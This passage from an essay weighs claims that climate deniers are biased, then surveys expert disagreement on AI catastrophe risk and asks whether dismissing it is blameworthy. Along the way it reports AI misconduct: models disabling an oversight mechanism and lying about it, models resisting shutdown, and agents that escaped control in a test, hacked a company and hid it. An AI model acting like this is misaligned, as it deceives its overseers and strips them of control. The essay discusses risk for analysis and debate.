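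The participants weren't much like Tex, either. About two thirds had a university degree, and the 362 Americans put the agreement at 88% before they read anything. A backfire among a few strongly distrustful people could easily go undetected in a sample like that.

Landrum and Slater, in *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research*, review the smaller experiments and report that researchers have rarely, if ever, found that consensus messages directly affect attitudes or support for policies. The 27-country test barely contradicts this, since a sample of 10,000 can pick up effects too small to show up among a few hundred people.

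They also point out that the wording matters. A message that gives a percentage usually raises people's estimates of scientific agreement, but in one experiment the phrase "an overwhelming majority" had no effect. Other researchers found that people think, on average, that a consensus requires 62% of scientists to agree, so someone who accepts that there is a consensus may still imagine a large minority of dissenters. Even "97%" may lead people to wonder what the other 3% know, and climate deniers have long presented those few as modern Galileos.

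Kahan thinks such messages must be ineffective, because Americans are still divided after more than a decade of campaigns. Landrum and Slater answer that many people may never have seen the messages, because their news sources don't carry them.

None of this settles whether deniers are biased. Someone who hardly changes his mind after learning that nearly all climate scientists agree may dislike the conclusion or distrust the scientists. Those who did change their minds had been at least partly uninformed, and they didn't cling to their old view once they learned more.

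### Whether the charge of bias defeats itself

Someone who accepts climate science has to explain why other people reject it, and she may say that they are biased. Philosophers call this *debunking*, because she dismisses their view on the basis of how they came to hold it. But Kahan found bias on both sides. If egalitarians also judge scientists by their conclusions, then her own belief may owe as much to her politics as the denier's does to his, and her argument seems to count against her own belief too.

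*Debunking the Climate Sceptic and the Threat of Self‐Defeat* (2026) gives three replies. The first is that researchers disagree about whether the experiments on cultural cognition reveal motivated reasoning, since the data also have a rational, Bayesian explanation. This removes Ruth's reason to doubt herself. But it protects the denier just as well, because the data then don't show that Dale is biased either.

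The second reply, that a pattern in a group isn't evidence that a particular member is biased, seems too strong as it stands. If nine in ten members of a club cheat at cards, I have some reason to suspect any one of them. But experiments on cultural cognition measure the average difference between groups, not the share of members who are biased, and that difference could come from a slight bias in everyone or a strong bias in a few. Critics of deniers should take this reply seriously, because they often go straight from a poll to a judgement about a neighbour. In Pew's survey, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to accept that humans are the main cause of warming. A gap that wide suggests that politics influences a great many people, but it isn't enough to establish whether politics influenced a particular person.

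The third reply is that evidence of bias isn't always evidence of error. A mother who is sure her son won a race is biased, but if the photograph shows him crossing the line first, her bias is no reason to doubt that he won. The article holds that this is especially clear for belief in human-caused warming. This is the best of the three replies because it doesn't protect both sides equally. Evidence from many independent researchers supports Ruth's belief, and Dale has nothing comparable.

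But Ruth can't check that evidence herself, so a critic could say that her confidence in the researchers also comes from her politics. She needs a way to judge experts that doesn't depend on liking their conclusions. Anderson's tests would work if Ruth applied them as strictly to scientists she agreed with as to those she didn't.

Even then, a critic who says Dale believes what suits him must accept that the same may be true of people on her own side who happen to be right.

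### Telling the two explanations apart

Researchers could measure what people believe before they see any evidence. They could then show the same argument to a liberal and a conservative who were equally confident that humans are warming the planet. If the two judged it alike, differences in earlier beliefs would explain the usual gap between the parties. If the conservative still thought it weaker, something else would be affecting that judgment, possibly what the conservative wants to believe.

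Kahan didn't change how much people reasoned, but other researchers have. If he is right that people use their skill to defend their side, people with time to think should be more partisan than people who are in a hurry or have to remember something else at the same time. The researchers tested this with arguments for and against human-caused warming. People who reasoned more made judgements that fitted better with their existing beliefs about the climate, but party loyalty had no greater influence on them. This counts against Kahan's explanation of why skilled conservatives are more sceptical, although it doesn't show how people came by their earlier beliefs.

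The most direct test is to change what people want without changing their evidence, as in the experiment with Harris, the invented embezzler whose defenders came to think him innocent. Researchers could tell some people that the remedy for climate change was a carbon tax and others that it was something they liked, such as nuclear power. The remedy has no bearing on whether the planet is warming, so a conservative who found the science more convincing when the remedy was nuclear power would seem to be basing his belief on what he wants. Levy could reply that a scientist who recommends nuclear power seems friendlier to conservatives, and that it is reasonable for them to trust her more. To answer him, researchers would have to keep the scientist the same and have somebody else propose the remedy.

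A motive for rejecting science doesn't always show that someone cares too little about others. The mechanic who believes what his neighbours believe may be afraid of losing them, and he probably doesn't know that this fear influences his beliefs. The fear is more forgivable than a wish to avoid a tax, though other people will suffer from his mistake either way. Someone who applies the quality-of-will view therefore needs to know which motive led a person to reject the science.

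Perhaps the best evidence about an individual's motives is whether he turns down information that is easy to get and that he has no reason to distrust. If Dale only wants the truth, he has no reason to refuse such information, since he can always give it little weight. Strat refused it when he wouldn't ask the climate scientist next door in case she told him to spend more on his house. Tex is harder to judge, because he thinks that climate scientists lie. But if a conservative engineer he trusts on everything else offered to go through the temperature records with him, and Tex made excuses, distrust would be a poor explanation.

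## How far experts agree about AI risk

Tex rejects a conclusion that nearly all climate scientists accept, and a parent who thinks the MMR vaccine causes autism rejects one that nearly all vaccine researchers accept. People who dismiss warnings about AI may not be going against the experts in the same way, because the experts disagree. AI risk here means the possibility that advanced AI causes a very large catastrophe, for example because people lose control of it. Experts agree more about some of the following four claims than others: that AI already does harm, that it could cause a catastrophe, that it is likely to, and that this may happen within years.

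### Harm that AI already does

Few researchers doubt that AI already harms people. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 experts, describes criminals using AI in cyberattacks and people using it to make fake sexual images, mostly of women and girls. Families have sued chatbot companies, alleging that the chatbots contributed to suicides.

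The largest recent survey of AI researchers also found that nearly all respondents worry about AI, but few think its risks outweigh its benefits. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers to take part in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", respondents most often named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%), and only 1.4% said that nothing worried them. But 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater.

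Experts also disagree about some present harms. The UN panel cites an American study in which employment among people aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to other workers. Danish researchers found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

### Whether a catastrophe is possible

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions under which people could lose control of AI. AI systems would need certain abilities, such as deceiving the people who test them, working alone for long periods and copying themselves to other computers. They would also need a tendency to use those abilities against people's wishes. Finally, somebody would have to deploy them where they could do serious damage, such as in running a power grid.

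Bengio and colleagues judged from evidence published before December 2025 that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, though researchers had seen rudimentary forms of them in laboratories. In one experiment, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

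Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The survey was small, and experts who agreed may still think the risk is tiny. Even Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, has put the probability of an AI catastrophe below 0.01% rather than at zero.

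### The sceptics' arguments

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the methods behind today's AI. He thinks the danger is negligible because engineers decide what AI systems are for. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sums up his position as "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". He has compared AI to the jet engine, which engineers made very safe by improving it step by step.

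The main difficulty with this argument is that AI developers train a system on examples instead of specifying its goals the way an engineer specifies a part, so it may learn something they didn't intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. LeCun could reply that the researchers noticed the mistake, as engineers do when they test an engine. But unlike engines, some AI models can now recognise a test, which Bengio and colleagues say could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed until a model is in use.

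The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also think people confuse intelligence with power. In their view, a system can only do the damage its access allows, however clever it is, so companies and governments can control it by restricting what it may do and by auditing and monitoring it.

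This is a strong argument against stories in which a clever machine takes over the world overnight. It is weaker if organisations hand over access faster than they learn to supervise it. The UN panel notes that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week and that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. Bengio and colleagues add that competition may push companies to spend less on safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all this and answer that supervision should improve. Their disagreement with those who warn of catastrophe would then be about how hard it will be to supervise systems that nobody has yet had to supervise.

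Some sceptics expect smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting. A few forecasters in a 2026 survey gave this reason for thinking AI would not kill a tenth of humanity. The argument works if the first serious accident is small enough to learn from.

### How likely experts think it is

The most widely quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group. It asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the question treats researchers as if they could foresee the future, and that AI Impacts has a particular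 interest in existential risk.

In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry. This figure measures their priorities, though it is often taken to show how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is happening already. The survey also counted some related answers separately: 4% named alignment and control (whether AI does what people want), 2% named advanced AI, and 1% named disempowerment. Together with the 3%, these come to at most about 10%.

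Their survey also had a low response rate. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those they invited. AI has improved a great deal since the survey. According to the UN panel, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent estimates. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked AI experts how likely it was that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed over a tenth of the world's population within five years. That would mean more than 800 million deaths. The experts answered once on the assumption that AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and once on the assumption that by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median answers:

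| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The typical expert therefore doesn't expect a catastrophe on this scale in either case, but few people would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. The experts' answers also depend heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve, so two who agree about the danger of very capable AI could give very different figures because one doubts it will arrive soon.

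*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts that researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland ran in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations carry on as they are.

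Much of the difference comes from how the researchers defined a catastrophe. In the Delphi study, it could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a harm such as the collapse of privacy. AI could cause $100 billion in damage without threatening humanity. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. The Delphi study also reported averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while the institute reported medians.

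### How soon it might happen

Experts expect serious accidents much sooner than a global catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, compared with 70% among superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions, and 35% among the public. If such an event happens, the experts thought there was an even chance it would come by 2035, which implies roughly a 30% chance overall by then.

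They thought a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 was very unlikely, even with rapid progress. Others are more worried about the next few years. In an Institute for Security and Technology survey on AI and national security, 33% of respondents expected AI to be permanently beyond human control within 10 years. In the same survey, 40% put the chance of AI killing at least 10 million people at 5% or more, so many of those who expect a loss of control may not expect it to be deadly.

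Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could slow down by 2030, continue at its current pace, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research.

### The two international reports

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, leads a writing team of more than 30 people. Experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations comment on drafts, as do companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the writers decide what goes in. Kapoor belongs to the writing group and Narayanan is a senior adviser, so the people who worked on the report did not all agree with one another beforehand.

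The UN panel is newer. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The members first met in March and finished their preliminary report within three months. They warn that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods for managing the risks, which "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. They don't say how likely a catastrophe is, and they describe the report as a broad consensus from which individual members may differ on particular points.

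Many people hope these bodies will do for AI what the IPCC does for the climate. The IPCC takes several years over each assessment, and its authors must respond to comments from experts and governments on successive drafts. Governments then approve the main summary line by line, so even oil exporters have accepted its wording. No government has approved either AI report in this way. IPCC authors also use agreed terms for how probable their findings are, such as "very likely" for at least 90%. They can do this because researchers have measured the climate for decades, whereas the AI panels have to assess systems that don't exist yet.

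The two AI reports are also less independent than they look. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, two more members of the UN panel advised him on the *International AI Safety Report*, and the panel cites that report repeatedly. We should therefore count their agreement as somewhat more than one opinion but less than two.

### Who counts as an expert

Anderson asks laypeople to check a speaker's expertise, honesty and responsiveness to criticism, and then whether experts agree. Her test of expertise gave a clear result for the Oregon Petition, because hardly any of the signatories had studied the climate, but it doesn't settle much about AI. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun shared the Turing Award, and all three belong in Anderson's highest grade, the leaders of a field. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which lists well-known people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe,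 gives 20% for Bengio and 10–20% for Hinton. Both figures are at least a thousand times LeCun's.

It isn't even clear which field's experts count. People who build AI systems know how those systems work, but that doesn't make them experts on how governments would respond to an accident or how fast hospitals will adopt new software. Some researchers specialise in AI safety, the study of how AI could go wrong and how to prevent it. Field found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in that subject. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The experts who were least concerned were the least familiar with such ideas.

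This could mean that sceptics would worry more if they knew the arguments, but it could equally mean that people who worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Most people who choose a career in AI safety already thought it was important, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much self-selection can matter. People who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard gave a median estimate of around 50% before it began, ten times the researchers' median in 2023.

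### Who gains from warning and from dismissing

Anderson tells laypeople to look for conflicts of interest. Fossil fuel companies had an obvious motive to spread doubt about climate change, whereas some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from people who sell it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

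People rarely say that their own product might destroy civilisation, so this looks like an admission against interest, which normally makes testimony more credible. Critics answer that the warning serves his interests, because it makes the product sound powerful and because strict rules would hurt small competitors more than a rich company. In a 2025 article for the *New York Times*, Amodei called for a national transparency standard that would require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they test for dangers and deal with them. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

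Sacks may be right about the strategy, but a company can lobby for rules that suit it and still be right about the danger. The charge also fits some of those giving warnings much better than others. Bengio and Hinton work mainly outside the companies and have no obvious reason to want Anthropic protected from competition. In 2023 many employees of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. If governments acted on it, development might slow, which could cost the employees money, since many own shares in their companies. They might hope a slowdown would protect their company's lead, but counting on that seems risky. The statement is good evidence that many insiders were worried, but it doesn't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

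People who warn about AI from outside the companies can have interests too. Researchers at safety organisations depend on donors who take the danger seriously, and Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit working on safer AI. But sceptics have at least as much to gain. An AI company that persuades the public not to worry can sell more and avoid regulation, and LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made many of his best-known criticisms of such warnings. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI's risks.

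The University of Queensland (2026) says that the Delphi researchers separated answers from names to limit the influence of individual interests. Anonymity can free experts from pressure to please an employer or a donor, but they may have come to believe what their jobs reward them for believing.

### What would count as a track record

Laypeople can sometimes judge experts by their past predictions, as they could with Krauthammer's predictions about Iraq. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The superforecasters put it at 2.3% and the AI experts at 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, much earlier than many experts had predicted, according to the UN panel. Both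 groups had underestimated AI's progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

These forecasts were about AI's abilities, so they don't show who is right about catastrophes. Someone who correctly predicts more capable systems may have no special insight into whether people can control them. But the results matter indirectly, because the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if AI progressed rapidly. Anyone who gives a low figure mainly because they expect slow progress should raise it if progress keeps exceeding the forecasts. This doesn't apply to LeCun's argument that engineers will make AI safe however capable it becomes.

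Nobody can check forecasts of catastrophe in time for the results to be useful. If an expert gives a 5% chance of disaster by 2050 and nothing happens, she may well have been right. Some narrower predictions are easier to check. In the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares and colleagues explained why an AI system with a goal might resist attempts to shut it down. The UN panel reports that AI systems in laboratories have since broken their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. That counts in favour of the safety researchers. Sceptics can reply that researchers designed the situations to provoke such behaviour, and that a model may only be imitating stories about rebellious machines. The prediction has come true in the laboratory, but it is uncertain how far this applies to AI in ordinary use.

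Anderson put more weight on whether people answer their critics. Serious people on both sides do well by that standard. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, published a reply to objections to its methods, and O'Donovan and colleagues direct readers to it even though they reject her approach. Narayanan and Kapoor helped with a report whose chair is far more worried than they are. The man who kept repeating that there were no transitional fossils failed this test immediately. A layperson could use the test to rule out someone like him in the AI debate, but not to choose between Bengio and Narayanan.

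### Whether there is a consensus

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which argues for halting the race to build AI far more capable than humans, claims a "broad consensus" that catastrophic outcomes pose a significant threat. It notes that hundreds of prominent people signed the 2023 statement about extinction, but the signatures don't show how many experts declined to sign. The paper also cites the 2023 survey, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That is a large share, but the other 62% gave a lower figure. By contrast, hardly any climate experts doubt that humans are the main cause of warming.

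O'Donovan and colleagues are equally hasty in concluding from their survey that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. Half of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match humans at most mental tasks, is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. They also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

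Nearly all experts accept that AI already does harm, and most of those who have been asked think a catastrophe is possible enough to deserve some concern. They disagree about whether it is likely and whether it could happen within years. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement when experts are divided. With AI, that means being unsure whether a catastrophe will happen, as the typical expert in the 2026 forecasts is. Even LeCun does not put the risk at zero, so laypeople who do are claiming more certainty than he does.

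## Whether dismissing warnings about AI can be blameworthy

Some writers, mostly journalists and bloggers, now call people who dismiss warnings about AI "deniers", and blame them much as others blame people who reject climate science. These writers don't all mean the same thing by the accusation, and philosophers have written little about whether such blame is fair. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) notes that doubts about the danger have had "limited rigorous treatment" in academic work. It evaluates whether three common arguments against worrying are sound, but not whether anyone is at fault for accepting them. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to their critics, debate whether people can give very powerful AI systems human values, which also concerns the danger rather than blame.

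### The comparison with climate denial

The historian Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, tells his fellow progressives that "the deniers are us". He recalls that climate deniers first said the climate wasn't warming, then that humans weren't the cause, then that it wouldn't be so bad. In his account, people who belittle AI have retreated in the same way. They called chatbots parrots that could only imitate, then said that no serious business was using them, and then that the whole industry was a financial bubble.

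Bregman is largely right about what AI can do, but most of his examples have little to do with catastrophe. Someone could accept that AI now writes most of the code in leading laboratories and still expect people to keep control of it. *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, by the writer Mounk, likewise lists three forms of denial: that AI is incompetent, that it only matches patterns, and that it will hardly affect the economy. A person could reject all three and still worry as little about extinction as LeCun does. Bregman does discuss dangers, including a chatbot that explained to a biosecurity expert how to make a germ resist treatment. But he also applies the comparison to people who want to stop AI by refusing to build data centres, some of whom want this because they fear AI.

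Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, criticizes people who dismiss the danger itself. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had lost control of some of its AI agents during a test and that they had hacked the technology company Hugging Face. Outside researchers later found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and tried to cover it up. Then Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Futrelle complains that many progressive critics of AI dismissed all this as marketing, and he doesn't see how Coxon could be advertising for a company he attacked as he resigned.

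The comparison has critics too. In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026), the lawyer Richard Stevens answers an article by the head of an AI company, who explained "AI denialism" as the first stage of grief at losing humanity's intellectual supremacy. Stevens says this confuses denialism, the rejection of established facts despite strong evidence, with denial, a common reaction to bad news. He argues that calling critics denialists prejudices readers against them before anyone has considered their reasons. Mind Matters belongs to the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design against the consensus of biologists, so it has a motive for disliking the word. Stevens is still right that an accuser first has to name the established fact being rejected.

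Other critics accept the comparison between climate and AI warnings and use it to dismiss both. *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* mocks the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who wrote one of the first popular books on global warming in 1989 and signed the 2023 statement about extinction from AI. McKibben explained that people had failed to heed the early warnings about climate change 35 years before, so it would be smart to think this one through.

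McKibben's comparison is better than the one between two kinds of denier because he compares AI now with climate change in about 1988, before the IPCC had published its first report. A layperson who doubted global warming then wasn't rejecting settled science. We can regret that so many people ignored the early warnings and still think them less to blame than someone who rejects the science today.

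### Which accusations need a consensus

Torcello's charge of pseudoskepticism doesn't apply to people who dismiss AI risk, because it covers only the rejection of settled science, and scientists haven't accepted that an AI catastrophe is likely. They may have formed their opinion carelessly, but that doesn't make them pseudoskeptics. Widening the definition to cover anyone who rejects what many experts say wouldn't help. People who worry about AI reject what LeCun and many others say, so nearly everyone with an opinion would count as a pseudoskeptic.

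The charge does apply to some narrower claims. Experts agree that AI already does harm, so someone who insisted that criminals never use it would be denying a settled fact. The same goes for someone who insisted that the attack on Hugging Face never happened, since OpenAI admitted it despite having good reason to play it down. Calling the reports "hype" is harder to judge, because it could mean that the attack was invented or only that it matters less than people think.

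Some people don't deny the danger but think other things matter more. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of an apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Deciding what deserves attention is partly a value judgement, and Torcello doesn't condemn value judgements. Researchers could, however, test the factual claim that fear of extinction crowds out concern about present harms.

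Climate deniers are also criticized for accusing those who warn them of dishonesty without evidence. This criticism carries over better to people who dismiss warnings about AI because it doesn't depend on a consensus. They often make the same accusation, and making it without evidence is wrong whoever turns out to be right about the facts. Ball's magazine article *We're all going to die, but not from AI* challenges the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story that the AI industry has imposed.

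Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI companies talk about future dangers so that politicians will neglect present ones. He contrasts them with the American cigarette executives who met in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence against their product by asking for more research. He points out that executives who called for a pause on new AI models in March 2023 didn't pause. He adds that the president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction from AI that September and pushed to weaken Europe's AI law a few months later.

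This is some evidence that the warnings were useful to the companies, but it doesn't show that anyone who gave them was insincere. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. He adds that the company leaders who give these warnings gave them before they had companies. Someone who knows this can still fairly say that a company profits from its warnings, but if they call the warnings merely a sales pitch, they are accusing many people of dishonesty on thin evidence.

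People on both sides also dismiss their opponents' views by explaining what causes them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts the arguments that podcast speakers make about AI risk, found six speakers who attributed complacency to causes such as denial and self-censorship. Two speakers thought that films and novels had taught people to be afraid, and one blamed men's anxiety about their status. Some of these explanations may be true of some people, but they are not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

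Torcello's case against people who fund climate denial applies only partly to AI. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the idea that warnings about AI are a paid influence campaign, though he grants that well-funded groups also spread the warnings. Torcello could assume that the danger from climate change was real, but a funder who doubts the danger from AI can reply that he is paying for one side of an open debate. He loses that defence if he pays for claims he knows to be false, such as the claim that a particular researcher has taken bribes.

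In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) also accuses Pinker, a psychologist and one of the best-known sceptics, of "dishonorable" public writing on the subject. Part of his complaint is that Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much better, and each time it did. Repeating a mistake is a fault whether or not experts agree about the risk, but Pinker's mistakes were about AI's abilities, not about whether people could control it.

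In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) also accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks that "doomerism may be counterproductive". He denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world by observing it. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, notes that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. They disagree about how likely the worst outcome is, and neither can appeal to a consensus on that question.

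### Russell's rule

Torcello quotes three rules that Bertrand Russell proposed in 1928 for people who aren't experts. When the experts agree, nobody should regard the opposite opinion as certain. When they disagree, "no opinion can be regarded as certain by a non-expert". When they all think there are insufficient grounds for a positive opinion, ordinary people would do well to suspend judgement.

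Russell didn't think experts were always right. His example was Einstein's figure for how far gravity bends light, which all the experts would have rejected not many years before it proved correct. But he held that non-experts must accept a unanimous expert opinion as more likely to be right than its opposite. Torcello demands something close to this for climate change.

Russell's second rule applies to AI, and it is milder than Torcello's and Anderson's advice to suspend judgement. It allows a person to think a catastrophe unlikely, or quite likely, as long as she doesn't treat it as certain either way.

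The rule therefore counts against confident dismissal. Taken literally, the headline of Ball's article breaks it, though editors often write headlines. The rule also counts against confident predictions of doom. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) describes protesters whose posters read "AI WILL KILL US ALL". Alexander, who, like Pinker, is not an AI researcher, follows the rule better. He helped to write *AI 2027*, a forecast with one ending in which an AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. But according to *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), he puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, which may be far too high but isn't certainty.

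Some sceptics might object that they are only applying a stricter standard of evidence. A commenter on the forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* defends them in this way, arguing that worriers treat such people as if they shared the worriers' picture of the world and were making bad choices within it, when in fact they have a more conservative view of what counts as evidence. This is a good defence of the claim that nobody has shown AI to be dangerous on this scale. It doesn't support the claim that AI isn't dangerous, because a lack of evidence for the danger doesn't by itself show that AI is safe.

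Russell's rule forbids certainty but not near-certainty, so a man who is 99.9999% sure that AI will never cause a catastrophe could say that he hasn't broken it. To show what is wrong with his opinion, we have to ask how confident he can reasonably be when experts disagree.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that Dale, who doubts climate science because his friends do, decides that he will at least defer to the experts about AI. He finds two groups. The first puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, and the second puts it at 10%. (These numbers are invented.) Dale finds the first group much more convincing, so he gives it 90% of the weight and the second group 10%:

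0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 0.09% + 1% = 1.09%

Dale gives nine times as much weight to the sceptics, who put the risk at 0.1%, as to the second group, who put it at 10%. His weighted average is about 1.1%, or one chance in 90. That is eleven times the sceptics' figure, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the group he mostly distrusts. If he cut that group's weight to 1%, he would still get about 0.2%, twice what the sceptics say. He would reach zero only if he gave the second group no weight and the sceptics put the risk at exactly zero. Deferring to divided experts therefore doesn't support treating the risk as zero. It doesn't support treating doom as certain either, because an average can't be higher than the highest figure in it.

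Averaging the estimates is open to dispute. It makes sense if the weights stand for Dale's confidence that each group is right, because the average then follows from the ordinary rules of probability. But if he thinks each group has noticed part of the truth, he could instead raise each group's odds to the power of its weight and multiply the results. The sceptics' odds are 1 to 999 and the worriers' are 1 to 9, so this gives a chance of about 0.16%, which is roughly a seventh of the first answer but still above zero. With this second method, though, a single expert who said exactly zero would bring the whole result down to zero, however little Dale trusted him, which seems a good reason not to accept estimates of exactly zero.

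A more serious difficulty is that the answer depends on which experts Dale counts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%. If Dale moves just 1% of the weight from the sceptics to Yampolskiy, his total nearly doubles, to 2.1%. The answer also depends on the experts' profession. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, AI safety researchers in that survey gave an average of 1.6 to the statement that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, while researchers and engineers in industry gave it 3.6. The gap is large, but its exact size is unreliable because only about ten of the people surveyed were safety researchers. Dale also has to make sure that both groups answered the same question, since experts may have different disasters or dates in mind.

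He could therefore get almost any small figure he liked by choosing experts who suit him. He can avoid this by trying several reasonable choices and seeing what the results have in common. The figures above give him anything from 0.16% to 2.1%. He can't tell which is best, but none of them would justify ignoring the subject.

Other critics doubt that the experts' figures mean anything. Robbins quotes Pinker, who called Alexander's estimate "moods with decimal points". *red teaming existential risk from ai*, another forum post, suggests that we should trust a doctor over an eight-year-old to read a brain scan, but perhaps trust them equally to predict an apocalypse, because nobody can foresee events that depend on so many assumptions.

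They may be right that nobody should take the decimal places seriously. But if experts can't foresee a catastrophe, they can't rule one out either, so this objection leaves Dale with no estimate rather than an estimate of zero. A critic could add that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. That is a reason to start from a low estimate, but a weaker one than it seems, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. Past failures also count less against researchers who can point to particular systems and tests than against a cult leader who names a date.

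Even if Dale accepts 1.1%, it isn't clear what he should do. If he multiplies it by the eight billion people alive today, he gets 88 million expected deaths, which seems to outweigh nearly anything else. But the same arithmetic can justify absurd things. Suppose a stranger says he will use magic to kill a trillion people unless you hand over your wallet, and you think there is one chance in a billion that he means it and can do it. That is a thousand expected deaths, so by this reasoning you should hand over the wallet.

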